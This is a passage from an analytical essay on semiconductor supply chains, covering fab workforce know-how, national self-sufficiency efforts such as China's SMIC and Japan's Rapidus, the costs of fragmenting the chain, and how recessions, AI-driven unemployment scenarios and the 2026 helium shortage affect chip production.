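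Training times vary just as widely. Quinn reports that many American courses for technicians last two to eight weeks. An engineer with a master's degree has spent five or six years at university before learning how a particular fab works. TSMC sent many of its first Arizona engineers to Taiwan for a year or more. The company later said the Arizona fab's yields were comparable to those in Taiwan, so know-how can move between continents if experienced people teach it.

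A working team can also replace its members, because newcomers can learn from colleagues as long as only a few people leave at a time. TSMC hired more than 9,200 people in 2025 while its workforce grew by about 6,700, which implies that about 2,500 left. Its employees have been there 8.9 years on average.

Recovery is much harder once a whole team has gone. The United States stopped making a material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left, as the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was faulty. They later discovered that the original had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The earlier workers had not known the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they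 knew would have left it out.

Fogbank was a secret material that one site made in small amounts, while chip know-how is spread over more people and companies. But a frontier process has thousands of steps where know-how could be lost in a similar way. An economy with enough engineers by headcount could still need years to restart a process that its last experienced team had abandoned.

### Today's shortages

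Chip companies say they cannot find enough people. In Taiwan they advertised an average of 47,000 openings a month in 2026 on the recruitment site 104 Job Bank, over 20 percent more than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor firms boost hiring, broaden talent search* (2026). Many of these openings are probably the same posts, advertised month after month. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Semiconductor Job Openings Surge as AI Demand Grows* reports that some types of job had more than a dozen vacancies for each eligible applicant. It also describes the 47,000 as people hired each month, which seems wrong because it would mean more than half a million hires a year.

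The shortage in Taiwan dates back to at least 2021. ISDP's *Taiwan's Labor Shortages in Key Sectors and the Skill Mismatch* reports 27,701 unfilled engineering posts that year and 34,000 vacancies of all kinds in May 2025. South Korea's chip industry association has forecast that the country will need 304,000 chip workers by 2031 and fall about 54,000 short.

The consulting firm McKinsey and two partner organisations estimated that the US industry would need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers. They expected a supply of about 62,000, leaving a gap of at least 127,000. Of the employers they asked, 73 percent had significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48 percent for technician jobs.

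These shortages are weak evidence that the world has too few people to make frontier chips, because the industry is expanding very fast and competing with software, aerospace and defence companies for the same graduates. The American study found that Arizona could close its projected gaps by attracting about 5 percent of the engineers and 2 percent of the technicians in related industries there. It also projected that 35 to 40 percent of master's and doctoral graduates in the field would leave the United States, a loss that depends partly on visa rules.

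Europe would be short of chip workers even if its industry stopped growing. Nearly 30 percent of its chip workers are likely to retire by 2030, while the number of graduates in relevant subjects grows by less than 1 percent a year, according to SEMI's *European Chips Skills Academy Publishes 2025 Skills Strategy Report*. The report forecasts a shortfall of about 10,800 skilled workers a year. If companies wait to hire replacements until their experienced engineers have left, nobody will be there to train the new workers.

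## Could one country or bloc do it alone?

No country has made frontier chips using only its own machines, materials and know-how. Some have tried to become more self-sufficient, and their results show how much a country can achieve with money and a large population.

### The Soviet Union and East Germany

Around 1960 the Soviet Union began building Zelenograd, a new city near Moscow for electronics research and production. By the late 1980s the country had about 290 million people, more than twice as many as Japan, whose companies then led the world in memory chips. Soviet chips still stayed years behind. The historian Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), blames a policy of copying American designs, which were out of date by the time Soviet factories could reproduce them. The Soviet chip market was also small despite the large population, because chipmakers sold mainly to the armed forces,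 while Japanese companies sold to consumers around the world. The Soviet Union also depended on Western production machines, many of which it bought illegally through front companies.

East Germany, with fewer than 17 million people, spent around 14 billion marks on microelectronics in the second half of the 1980s. In 1988 its engineers presented a working one-megabit memory chip, two to three years after Japanese companies had started selling theirs. According to the planners' figures, an older 256-kilobit chip cost more than 500 marks to make but sold for 4 or 5 West German marks on the world market. At the internal rate East German exporters used, about 4.4 East German marks to one West German mark, the domestic chip cost about 25 times the world price. Despite its spending, the programme still needed technology from the Japanese company Toshiba and machines that the secret police helped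 to smuggle in. Central planning had many problems unrelated to scale, so East Germany is not a clean test of whether its economy was too small.

### China's 7 nanometre chips

China has 1.4 billion people and an economy of about $20 trillion, roughly a sixth of world output. Its national and local chip funds have raised $142 billion, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by the consulting firm BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. The funds invest over many years and hope to get the money back, so the figure is not directly comparable with grants.

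SMIC, China's largest foundry, cannot buy EUV machines. It uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose 193-nanometre wavelength is too long to print the finest lines directly. SMIC makes those lines with multiple patterning. A machine prints lines whose centres are 128 nanometres apart. The fab coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two thinner lines 64 nanometres apart. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 32 nanometres.

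Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured that spacing by cutting open a phone processor made for the Chinese electronics company Huawei. The chip was made on SMIC's newest process, N+3, and has 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6 process, which entered volume production in 2020, fits 108 million in the same area, and its current 3 nanometre process fits about 224 million.

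Each extra patterning step takes time, needs more masks and adds a chance of misalignment. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished AI processor, compared with three at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC does not publish its costs or its yields, the share of chips that work. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable wafers and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. On those figures, a working chip from SMIC cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC. SMIC's yields have probably improved since then.

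Huawei's designs suggest that defects are still a problem. Its main AI processor in 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 2026 model, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At an illustrative rate of 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 30 percent of the smaller ones.

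SMIC can probably go further without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nanometre process from 2020. N+3 appeared in a phone five years after N6, and N+4 will be about eight years behind TSMC's 5 nanometre process if it arrives in 2028, when Huawei is likely to use it for an AI processor. A government might pay for further progress by this route, although Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that experts doubt it would make economic sense.

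### Whose machines?

China made its 7 nanometre chips on DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 China spent $38 billion with the five largest American, Japanese and Dutch machine makers, 66 percent more than in 2022. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, calculates that this was 39 percent of the five companies' revenue.

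Chinese companies are doing better in chipmaking equipment other than lithography. Between 2019 and 2024, their share of the world market rose by eight percentage points both in dry etching and in machines that polish wafers flat, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But CSET still regards lithography as the critical constraint.

The most advanced Chinese lithography machine comes from Yuliangsheng, a company in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* compares it to a model that ASML designed in 2008. SMIC is testing the Yuliangsheng machine, and Huawei is paying suppliers and persuading fabs to try their products. The machine's projection lenses reportedly come from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells such optics only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).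 Some other critical parts come from Japan.

James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output of these machines at five a year, compared with 130 at ASML. If each lasted 20 years, five a year would keep 100 in service, far fewer than China's fabs already use. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese machines of this type to reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, according to Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. So China can operate its advanced fabs, and even develop better processes for them, but it cannot yet renew them without foreign machines. Evidently a country can develop new processes before it can replace its own equipment, as long as it can stockpile foreign machines.

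China is also working on EUV. A laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). At the time of the report, the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML had its earliest working machine in 2001 and took nearly two decades from then to produce commercial chips. China already knows that the method works and has former ASML engineers, whom it offered signing bonuses of $420,000 or more. The team has also taken parts from old ASML machines and obtained restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, so it is a poor guide to what a country could do without people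 who have built such a machine before.

The optics and the light source are far from ready. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV source that produces 15 watts and is, by the company's count, 90 percent Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's early production machines ran at about 250 watts and could expose 125 wafers an hour. If speed is proportional to power, a 15-watt source would allow seven or eight wafers an hour.

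### Why memory limits China's AI chips

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI processors in 2026 and NVIDIA will make 5.9 million, according to the research group Epoch AI. NVIDIA's are also much faster. Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 processors, and NVIDIA's will have that of 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA.

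Shortages of logic chips explain little of the gap in volume. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would be able to start 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2026. Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 of them. The shortage is in high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by the source of the memory:

| Memory | Processors |
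|---|---|
| Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory fabs, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce in 2028.

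The forecast may prove too low. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next AI processor by three quarters, to early 2027, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT began mass production of a new generation of DRAM. However, a faster processor design does not fix the shortage of memory.

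China cannot use much of the capacity in its new logic fabs to make AI processors until its memory production catches up, so a count of those fabs overstates how many AI processors it can make.

### Rapidus

Japan's economy is about a fifth the size of China's. In 2022, with government backing, eight large Japanese companies founded Rapidus to make 2 nanometre chips in Hokkaido. Before then, Japanese factories had made no logic chips in the 10 to 22 nanometre range, so Rapidus is trying to skip several generations.

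Rapidus does not aim to be self-sufficient. It licensed its process from the American company IBM, sent more than 100 engineers to IBM's research site in New York State, and bought EUV machines from ASML. In July 2025 it announced that its pilot line had produced working 2 nanometre transistors. It plans volume production for 2027 and has estimated that reaching that point would cost about ¥5 trillion (roughly $32 billion). Private companies initially put in only ¥7.3 billion. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by 2025 and planned to raise that to about ¥2.9 trillion.

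Like any company with a single fab, Rapidus will struggle to cover its research costs. Licensing IBM's work reduces those costs, but its first wafers will probably have low yields, and TSMC will have been making 2 nanometre chips for about two years by the time Rapidus starts production. Rapidus hopes to charge more for fast delivery of small orders, but whether it can survive commercially won't be clear until after 2027. So far, it has shown that a country can get from almost nothing to working frontier transistors in three years if other countries sell it the process and the machines.

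### TSMC in Arizona

The United States has tried to bring frontier fabs back with $39 billion in grants and a tax credit for chip factories, which Congress raised from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. TSMC received a grant of $6.6 billion and plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Its first fab there began making 4 nanometre chips in late 2024, and the company plans to make 3 nanometre chips in a second fab in 2027.

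Estimates of the extra cost vary widely. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost 50 percent more than in Taiwan. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that her company's chips from Arizona would cost 5 to 20 percent more.

A 2026 analysis by McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, helps explain the difference. It compares identical fabs in different countries, each making 400,000 wafers a year at 28 nanometres. Building the fab costs at least twice as much in the United States or Europe as in Taiwan, but construction is only 10 to 15 percent of the lifetime cost of a Taiwanese wafer, so doubling it adds only that much to the total. Construction explains 30 to 40 percent of the cost gap, so a wafer made in the United States or Europe must cost roughly a third more than one made in Taiwan. The institute's figures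 for Germany are consistent with this. A wafer made there costs about $4,000 without subsidies and $3,000, close to the Taiwanese cost, with a subsidy for around half the investment.

Machines make up more of the cost at the frontier than at 28 nanometres, and they cost about the same everywhere, so the percentage penalty for manufacturing in America should be smaller. That makes Su's range more plausible than Chang's figure. But Su was describing what a customer pays, and TSMC may be accepting a lower profit in Arizona.

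TSMC's Arizona fabs still depend heavily on Taiwan, where the company develops its new processes before introducing them abroad. When NVIDIA and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for NVIDIA's Blackwell processor in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel is less dependent on Taiwan because it developed its 18A process in the United States and makes chips with it in Arizona. But like TSMC, Intel buys its EUV machines from the Netherlands.

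### The price of splitting the chain

In April 2021 BCG and the SIA published the best-known estimate of what full self-sufficiency would cost. In their scenario, every major region builds enough capacity to meet its own demand for chips of all kinds. They estimated that this would require at least $1 trillion upfront and another $45 billion to $125 billion a year, and would raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent.

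In 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues restated the result as prices 35 to 65 percent *lower* than they would be with localised chains, which is a much stronger claim. If localisation raised the price of a $100 chip to between $135 and $165, as in the 2021 version, today's price would be only 26 to 39 percent lower. A 65 percent reduction would imply that the localised chip cost $286. The 2021 version is the one to use, though with some caution because the SIA's members benefit from subsidies and lose sales when governments restrict trade.

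Even $125 billion a year is only 0.1 percent of current world output. The estimate's more serious weakness is that it treats self-sufficiency mainly as a matter of money. China's experience with lenses and memory suggests that time and know-how are harder to obtain than money.

McKinsey Global Institute's cost gap also depends on open trade. In its model, machines and materials account for about 60 percent of the cost of a wafer, and their prices hardly vary by region because the same few companies supply everyone. The one-third penalty is the added cost of moving a fab while still buying from those companies, so a bloc that had to develop its own machines would face a larger one.

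What companies are actually building is a more dispersed version of the same network. Varadarajan and colleagues expected $2.3 trillion of private investment in fabs between 2024 and 2032, or about $256 billion a year, compared with $72 billion a year in the decade to 2022. They projected the following shares of capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres:

| Location | 2022 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|
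| Taiwan | 69% | 47% |
| South Korea | 31% | 9% |
| United States | 0% | 28% |
| Europe and Japan | 0% | about 12% |
| China | 0% | 2% |

Intel cancelled its German fab in 2025, which removed much of Europe's forecast share. China's forecast share already looks too low. SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month would be about 4 percent of the capacity the OECD counted below 20 nanometres, and a larger share of the capacity below 10.

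### Zeihan's argument and the case for a bloc

The American geopolitical writer Peter Zeihan argues in *The End of the World Is Just the Beginning* (2022) that frontier chip production cannot survive deglobalisation. In his account, the US Navy has kept the seas safe for everyone's trade since 1945, but the United States is losing interest in doing so. Without that protection, industries that move parts among many countries would break down. He expects advanced chip production to be among the first to fail, because it depends on many specialised companies in many places, while production of older chips would continue.

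The opposing view is that a large enough bloc could keep production going at a higher cost. The table compares four candidates, assuming each spends 0.8 percent of its output on the supply chain, about the share the world spends on all chips at 2025 memory prices. The allied bloc is the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

| | Output | 0.8% of output | People |
|---|---|---|---|
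| Japan | $4 trillion | $35 billion | 120 million |
| China | $20 trillion | $160 billion | 1.4 billion |
| United States | $32 trillion | $255 billion | 340 million |
| Allied bloc | $60 trillion | $480 billion | 1 billion |

On the central estimates, a minimal chain costs about $50 billion a year and needs a population of roughly 100 million. China far exceeds both thresholds but still cannot make frontier chips. Either the estimates are too low or something other than size is holding China back. The second explanation fits the evidence better, since China's worst gaps are in the products that other countries refuse to sell it, and it has had less than a decade to replace them. Still, no country has shown that an economy of that size is sufficient.

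Zeihan is right about individual countries. Every programme described here, including the two richest, imported machines or know-how that it could not have produced in time. His argument is much weaker against the allied bloc. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, companies from the United States, the EU and Japan earned 91 percent of world revenue from chipmaking equipment in 2022, and American and European companies earned 93 percent of the revenue from design software and licensed circuit blocks. Taiwan and South Korea add the frontier fabs and most of the high-bandwidth memory. The bloc already contains nearly all of the frontier chain, so it would not have to rebuild it.

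But the bloc would need to keep trading across two oceans. Frontier chips suit this better than most goods because a year's output is light enough to send by air. Chipmaking machines can also be flown once they are taken apart. Fuel is a bigger weakness, since Taiwan and South Korea import most of their energy by sea.

The bloc also relies on China for some raw materials. In 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions less than two months later in a trade deal tied to rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. Other countries could build their own refineries, but the episode suggests they had not built enough.

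Losing Chinese customers would hurt the machine makers more than the foundries. The five largest machine makers had sales of about $97 billion in 2024, of which $38 billion came from China. The remaining $59 billion is close to their total sales in 2020, when ASML was already selling EUV machines and TSMC brought its 5 nanometre process into volume production. The machine makers could probably survive the loss, though they would have less to spend on research.

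### Keeping up with everyone else

A bloc that can make advanced chips may still fall steadily behind. Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistor density to stay at about half of TSMC's through 2030, so SMIC would improve at a similar rate from a lower base. But NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in finished processors should grow, because NVIDIA combines denser dies with larger packages. Its best chip is nearly seven times as powerful as Huawei's in 2026 and should be about 17.5 times as powerful in 2027. Huawei will need until late 2028 to approach the performance of a chip that NVIDIA released in late 2024.

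Whether such a lag matters depends on what the chips are used for. A missile, a car or a phone network can work well with chips made on a five-year-old process. Training the largest AI models is a competition, and a country that needs several times as many chips for the same work also needs more electricity, memory and packaging. China can partly compensate by connecting thousands of weaker processors, as Huawei already does.

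To keep pace with the rest of the world, an isolated China would have to spend about as much on research, roughly $30 billion a year at today's budgets, while also repeating work that others finished years ago. China could afford this, since Huawei alone spends about $25 billion a year on research, though most of that goes to other products. But chipmakers in an isolated bloc can learn only from the wafers made there, and the bloc's machine makers have fewer fabs in which to find faults.

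A gradual split is easier to survive than a sudden one. The US government began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, and China has used the time since then to buy machines, stockpile memory and recruit engineers from the companies it wants to replace. It has therefore made more progress than it could have after a complete break. The restrictions also gave Chinese suppliers customers they had lacked. SMIC had little reason to test an inferior lithography machine from Shanghai while it could buy as many machines as it liked from ASML.

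## What do recessions, input shortages and war do to chip production?

Three slumps since 2000 have tested whether the chip industry can keep advancing with less money. In the table, chip sales come from WSTS and machine sales from SEMI. Machines account for most of what chipmakers spend on new capacity.

| | 2001 | 2008 to 2009 | 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | $204 billion to $139 billion (−32%) | $256 billion in 2007 to $226 billion in 2009 (−11%) | $574 billion to $527 billion (−8%) |
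| Lowest utilization | about 65% | below 60% | about 75% at TSMC |
| Sales of chipmaking machines | $48 billion in 2000 to $20 billion in 2002 (−58%) | $43 billion in 2007 to $16 billion in 2009 (−63%) | $108 billion to $106 billion (−1%) |

The 2001 slump began when internet and telecoms companies, which had ordered far more equipment than they needed, stopped buying. TSMC used little more than 40 percent of its capacity that summer but still made a profit for the year. Intel, then the technology leader, raised its capital spending from $6.7 billion to $7.3 billion even though its revenue fell by a fifth. It started production on its 130 nanometre process in 2001 and on its 90 nanometre process in late 2003, keeping to its usual two-year interval between processes. Many smaller companies postponed new fabs, so the latest processes spread more slowly.

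The next slump was shorter and steeper. In the first quarter of 2009, world chip sales were 30 percent lower than a year earlier, and TSMC's revenue was down by more than half, though it still made a small profit. TSMC then raised its capital spending for the year to $2.7 billion, from $1.9 billion in 2008. Intel announced in February 2009 that it would spend $7 billion on fabs for its 32 nanometre process, and it began production on schedule that year. Weaker companies failed, and their competitors took over their customers. Qimonda, a German memory maker, filed for insolvency in January 2009. Elpida, the last big Japanese maker of DRAM, took government money in 2009 and went bankrupt in 2012.

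The 2009 slump may also have helped prevent a move to larger wafers. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they wanted to start using wafers 450 millimetres across in 2012. The machine makers would have had to redesign nearly everything they sold just as their orders collapsed, and the industry eventually dropped the plan. The machine makers had other objections too, so the slump was probably only part of the reason.

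In 2022 and 2023 the damage was mostly in memory, where sales fell 40 percent from their 2021 level as phone and computer makers used up the chips they had stockpiled during the pandemic. Micron's revenue halved in its 2023 financial year. It cut its wafer starts by almost 30 percent and its capital spending by about 40 percent, and delayed its next generation of DRAM, its first made with EUV, by about a year to 2025. This is the clearest case of a delayed node in the three slumps. SK hynix halved its investment, while Samsung kept its own steady even though its chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won (about $11 billion). TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometres in late 2022 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025, as planned.

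Machine makers suffered far more than foundries in the first two slumps. ASML's sales fell 58 percent between 2007 and 2009, yet it cut research spending by only about a tenth in 2009 and delivered its first EUV prototype in 2010. Total sales of chipmaking machines did not pass their 2000 level until 2017. The machine makers developed EUV lithography during those 17 years, so a supplier evidently does not need a growing market to keep advancing. In 2023 the machine makers almost entirely escaped a slump because Chinese customers bought 29 percent more.

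All three slumps were short, and the companies expected demand to recover. They would have had much less reason to keep paying for research if they had expected sales to stay low.

### The "Silicon Leash"

*The Silicon Leash*, an essay by the blogger dnhkng, describes a fall in demand that could last much longer. It argues that a superintelligent AI would depend on human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years, because it could not quickly replace EUV machines, fabs or the know-how to run them. But less capable AI systems might first wreck the economy that supports those chipmakers.

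In the essay's account, AI replaces office workers first, because a company can deploy software in an afternoon but needs years to build robots. By 2035 AI does about 70 percent of service work and 30 percent of physical work (dnhkng calls these figures illustrative). Unemployment passes 30 percent between 2030 and 2033. The essay divides the $656 billion that the world spent on chips in 2024 among companies ($350 billion to $400 billion), governments ($150 billion to $180 billion) and consumers ($100 billion to $120 billion). It models each part separately:

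corporate spending = *c* × GDP × (1 − *F*)

government spending = *g* × GDP × (1 − *B*/*T*)

consumer spending = 0.08 × *W* + 0.01 × *U*

Here *c* and *g* are constants, and *F* is a fear index that approaches 1 when unemployment reaches 30 percent. *B* is welfare spending, *T* is tax revenue, *W* is total wages and *U* is total universal basic income payments.

Companies get worried first and cut their chip spending by 40 percent, to $150 billion. A year later, governments halve theirs to $75 billion so they can pay for welfare. Consumer chip spending falls to $72 billion. The US government then introduces a basic income of $15,000 a year for 250 million adults, which costs $3.75 trillion. Recipients spend nearly all of it on rent, food and power, so only 1 percent, about $37 billion, reaches chipmakers. That brings consumer chip spending to $109 billion and total chip spending in 2035 to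 $334 billion.

That is barely above the essay's floor of about $300 billion, below which fabs would shut down rather than operate at a loss. According to dnhkng, a single fab is profitable at 80 percent utilization or more, breaks even at around 70 percent and becomes unsustainable below 50 to 60 percent. The essay cites sources for these percentages but not for the $300 billion.

A 40 percent cut to about $375 billion removes $150 billion and leaves $225 billion, but the essay's final sum mistakenly includes the $150 billion instead of the $225 billion. Correcting this raises the total to $409 billion, more than a third above the floor. The formulas also don't match the scenario the essay describes. American wages are about $12 trillion a year, and 8 percent of that is nearly $1 trillion, more than the whole world spent on chips in 2024. With *F* close to 1, the first formula would reduce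 corporate spending to almost nothing instead of cutting it by 40 percent.

For comparison with the floor, the world spent between $292 billion and $306 billion a year on chips from 2010 to 2013. In those years, Intel introduced its 22 nanometre process with a new transistor shape, TSMC introduced its 28 nanometre process, and the three largest chipmakers agreed to help pay for EUV.

Inflation makes $300 billion in 2011 worth about $440 billion today, and the cost of a new node has risen faster than inflation. A better comparison is 2023, when the industry sold $527 billion of chips while TSMC was making 3 nanometre chips and developing the 2 nanometre process. Progress at recent costs therefore needs less than $527 billion a year, though no recent slump has been deep enough to show how much less. If sales fell to $300 billion, a minimal frontier chain would take a sixth of them, at the central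 estimate of $50 billion a year. That may be possible if customers cut back on ordinary chips first.

The essay's utilization thresholds are a reasonable guide to when a company would build another fab, but they are too high as a guide to when it would close one. In 2023 UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes older chips, used about two thirds of its capacity and still had a gross margin of around 35 percent. TSMC used about three quarters of its capacity that year and kept 43 percent of its revenue as operating profit.

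An owner cannot recover a fab's depreciation by closing it. The model 2 nanometre fab has fixed costs other than depreciation of about $2.5 billion a year, and a full year's output brings in $16 billion more than its variable costs. Its owner therefore loses less by running it than by closing it at any utilization above about 16 percent (2.5 / 16). If the price of a wafer halved, this threshold would rise to 36 percent. These figures leave out research, which a company in trouble could cut. No owner would build a replacement fab at such low utilization or prices, so a permanent slump would still end production, but only after many years, as the machines wore out.

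The essay is more persuasive about suppliers. It argues that money from large technology companies might not be enough to keep the supply chain going. A photoresist maker also sells to car makers, medical device companies and others. If those customers disappeared, it might close the product line, and qualifying a new chemical supplier takes two to three years. Each technology company would also prefer to let the others pay. For most materials, though, the cost is so small that a single large customer could cover it. The machine makers are a greater worry because they would need tens of billions of dollars a year.

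How much companies would pay for AI matters more than any of this. Companies that replace their staff with AI have to buy computing, which needs chips. In the essay, 40 million Americans lose their jobs. It compares a junior analyst's $80,000 salary with an AI subscription at $20 a month. At that subscription price, replacing all 40 million would bring AI companies less than $10 billion a year. If employers instead paid a tenth of the analyst's salary for each worker they replaced, AI companies would receive $320 billion a year, much of which would go on chips. Competition might push the price towards the lower figure, but harder work also uses more computing.

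Mass unemployment has not always stopped industrial research. US unemployment reached about 25 percent in the Great Depression, but American manufacturers' research laboratories employed about 6,300 scientists and engineers in 1927, 10,900 in 1933 and 27,800 in 1940, according to the economic historian Alexander Field. However, the American economy was recovering for most of the time between 1933 and 1940, and dnhkng does not expect a recovery.

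### A fall in AI spending

A sudden drop in spending on AI is a more immediate risk than mass unemployment. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI processors as well as processors for ordinary computers and servers, provided 68 percent of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, up from 42 percent three years earlier. 24/7 Wall St. reported that December that the main index of American chip shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Orders had not fallen by then, and WSTS had just raised its sales forecast.

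TSMC could lose much of its high-performance computing business and remain a large company. Its sales for 2026 should be about $176 billion. If high-performance computing is 68 percent of that and falls by half, total sales would drop to $116 billion, slightly less than in 2025. If it falls by 80 percent, they would drop to $80 billion, still more than the $76 billion of 2022.

But TSMC would have many more fabs to pay for than it had in 2022. Suppose its depreciation has reached $40 billion a year by the time of the slump, and it spends $22 billion on running its fabs, $10 billion on research and $3 billion on administration. Its costs would be $75 billion, so sales of $80 billion would leave a profit of only $5 billion. It would have almost no reason to order machines. If machine sales fell by 63 percent, as they did between 2007 and 2009, they would drop from about $135 billion in 2026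 to $50 billion, a little below their 2017 level. The machine makers prepared EUV for volume production on about that much revenue, but they now have far larger research budgets, which they would have to cut.

Chipmakers limit the danger of a downturn by expanding cautiously. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported in May that TSMC's capacity had become the main bottleneck for AI companies, and that chipmakers were still reluctant to expand aggressively. A company that builds too little loses sales during a boom but has fewer empty fabs afterwards.

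Sales for the whole industry are also far above the essay's floor of $300 billion. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* forecasts that chip sales will exceed $2 trillion in 2027, a year after passing $1 trillion. Sales would have to fall 83 percent from the $1.8 trillion forecast for 2026 to reach the floor. Much of the 2026 total comes from high memory prices, but even with memory at 2025 prices, sales would have to fall 71 percent. The largest annual fall so far was 32 percent, in 2001.

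### Hormuz and helium

At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and most shipping stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The stoppage held up a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 percent. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas.

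Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) argued that chip production would probably continue even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption, at a cost of roughly $3 billion. Epoch AI puts this at under 3 percent of TSMC's revenue, though the same figures come to slightly over 3 percent. A tenfold rise in electricity prices would add costs equal to about 30 percent of revenue, which TSMC could afford because its operating profit was more than half of its revenue.

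Its customers could also absorb higher costs. In Epoch AI's example, NVIDIA sells a processor for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000, of which perhaps $5,000 covers the suppliers' own costs. Physical shortages would be more serious, because fabs cannot buy electricity that their country does not have. Epoch AI's author suspected that Taiwan and South Korea would ration other businesses before the fabs, and thought the US government might step in to secure gas for Taiwan.

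Fabs use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the chip industry uses about 24 percent of the world's supply. After the world lost a third of its supply, the remainder was still nearly three times what chipmakers needed. They could get enough by outbidding other users, such as makers of medical scanners and fibre-optic cable, though moving the gas to Asia might be difficult. Epoch AI's author claimed no expertise in helium and called the whole analysis tentative.

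The shortage lasted much longer than South Korea's reserves, which the government had expected to last through June. Taiwan was especially exposed. Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of its imports of rare gases, including helium, in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). On 10 July, China temporarily banned helium exports, which Hsiao (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*) took as a sign that the Chinese government did not expect the risk to pass quickly.

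Buyers switched to American gas. By mid-July the United States was the largest supplier of helium and other rare gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that the US government added helium to its list of critical materials in October because of its role in chipmaking. About 30 percent of the world's helium supply was still cut off in early November, according to *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (Marketplace, 2026). Other inert gases are far more expensive.

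If the shortage reduced chip output, the loss was too small to stand out in the industry's results. In October TSMC raised its sales forecast for the year, and its profit margins stayed high. Epoch AI's argument has held up so far. Something similar happened in 2022. Ukraine supplied at least half of the neon that chipmakers used until its two main producers stopped work that March. dnhkng notes that the industry got through on stockpiles and recycling.

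Chipmakers can secure helium by outbidding other users only while enough is on sale. The United States and the Gulf each produce about a third of the world's helium. If both supplies were unavailable, the remaining third would be only 1.4 times what chipmakers use, and hospitals would need some of it. China's ban also shows that a government can keep a material at home however much foreign buyers offer. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warned that chipmakers were replacing dependence on one country with dependence on another.

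### What losing Taiwan would cost

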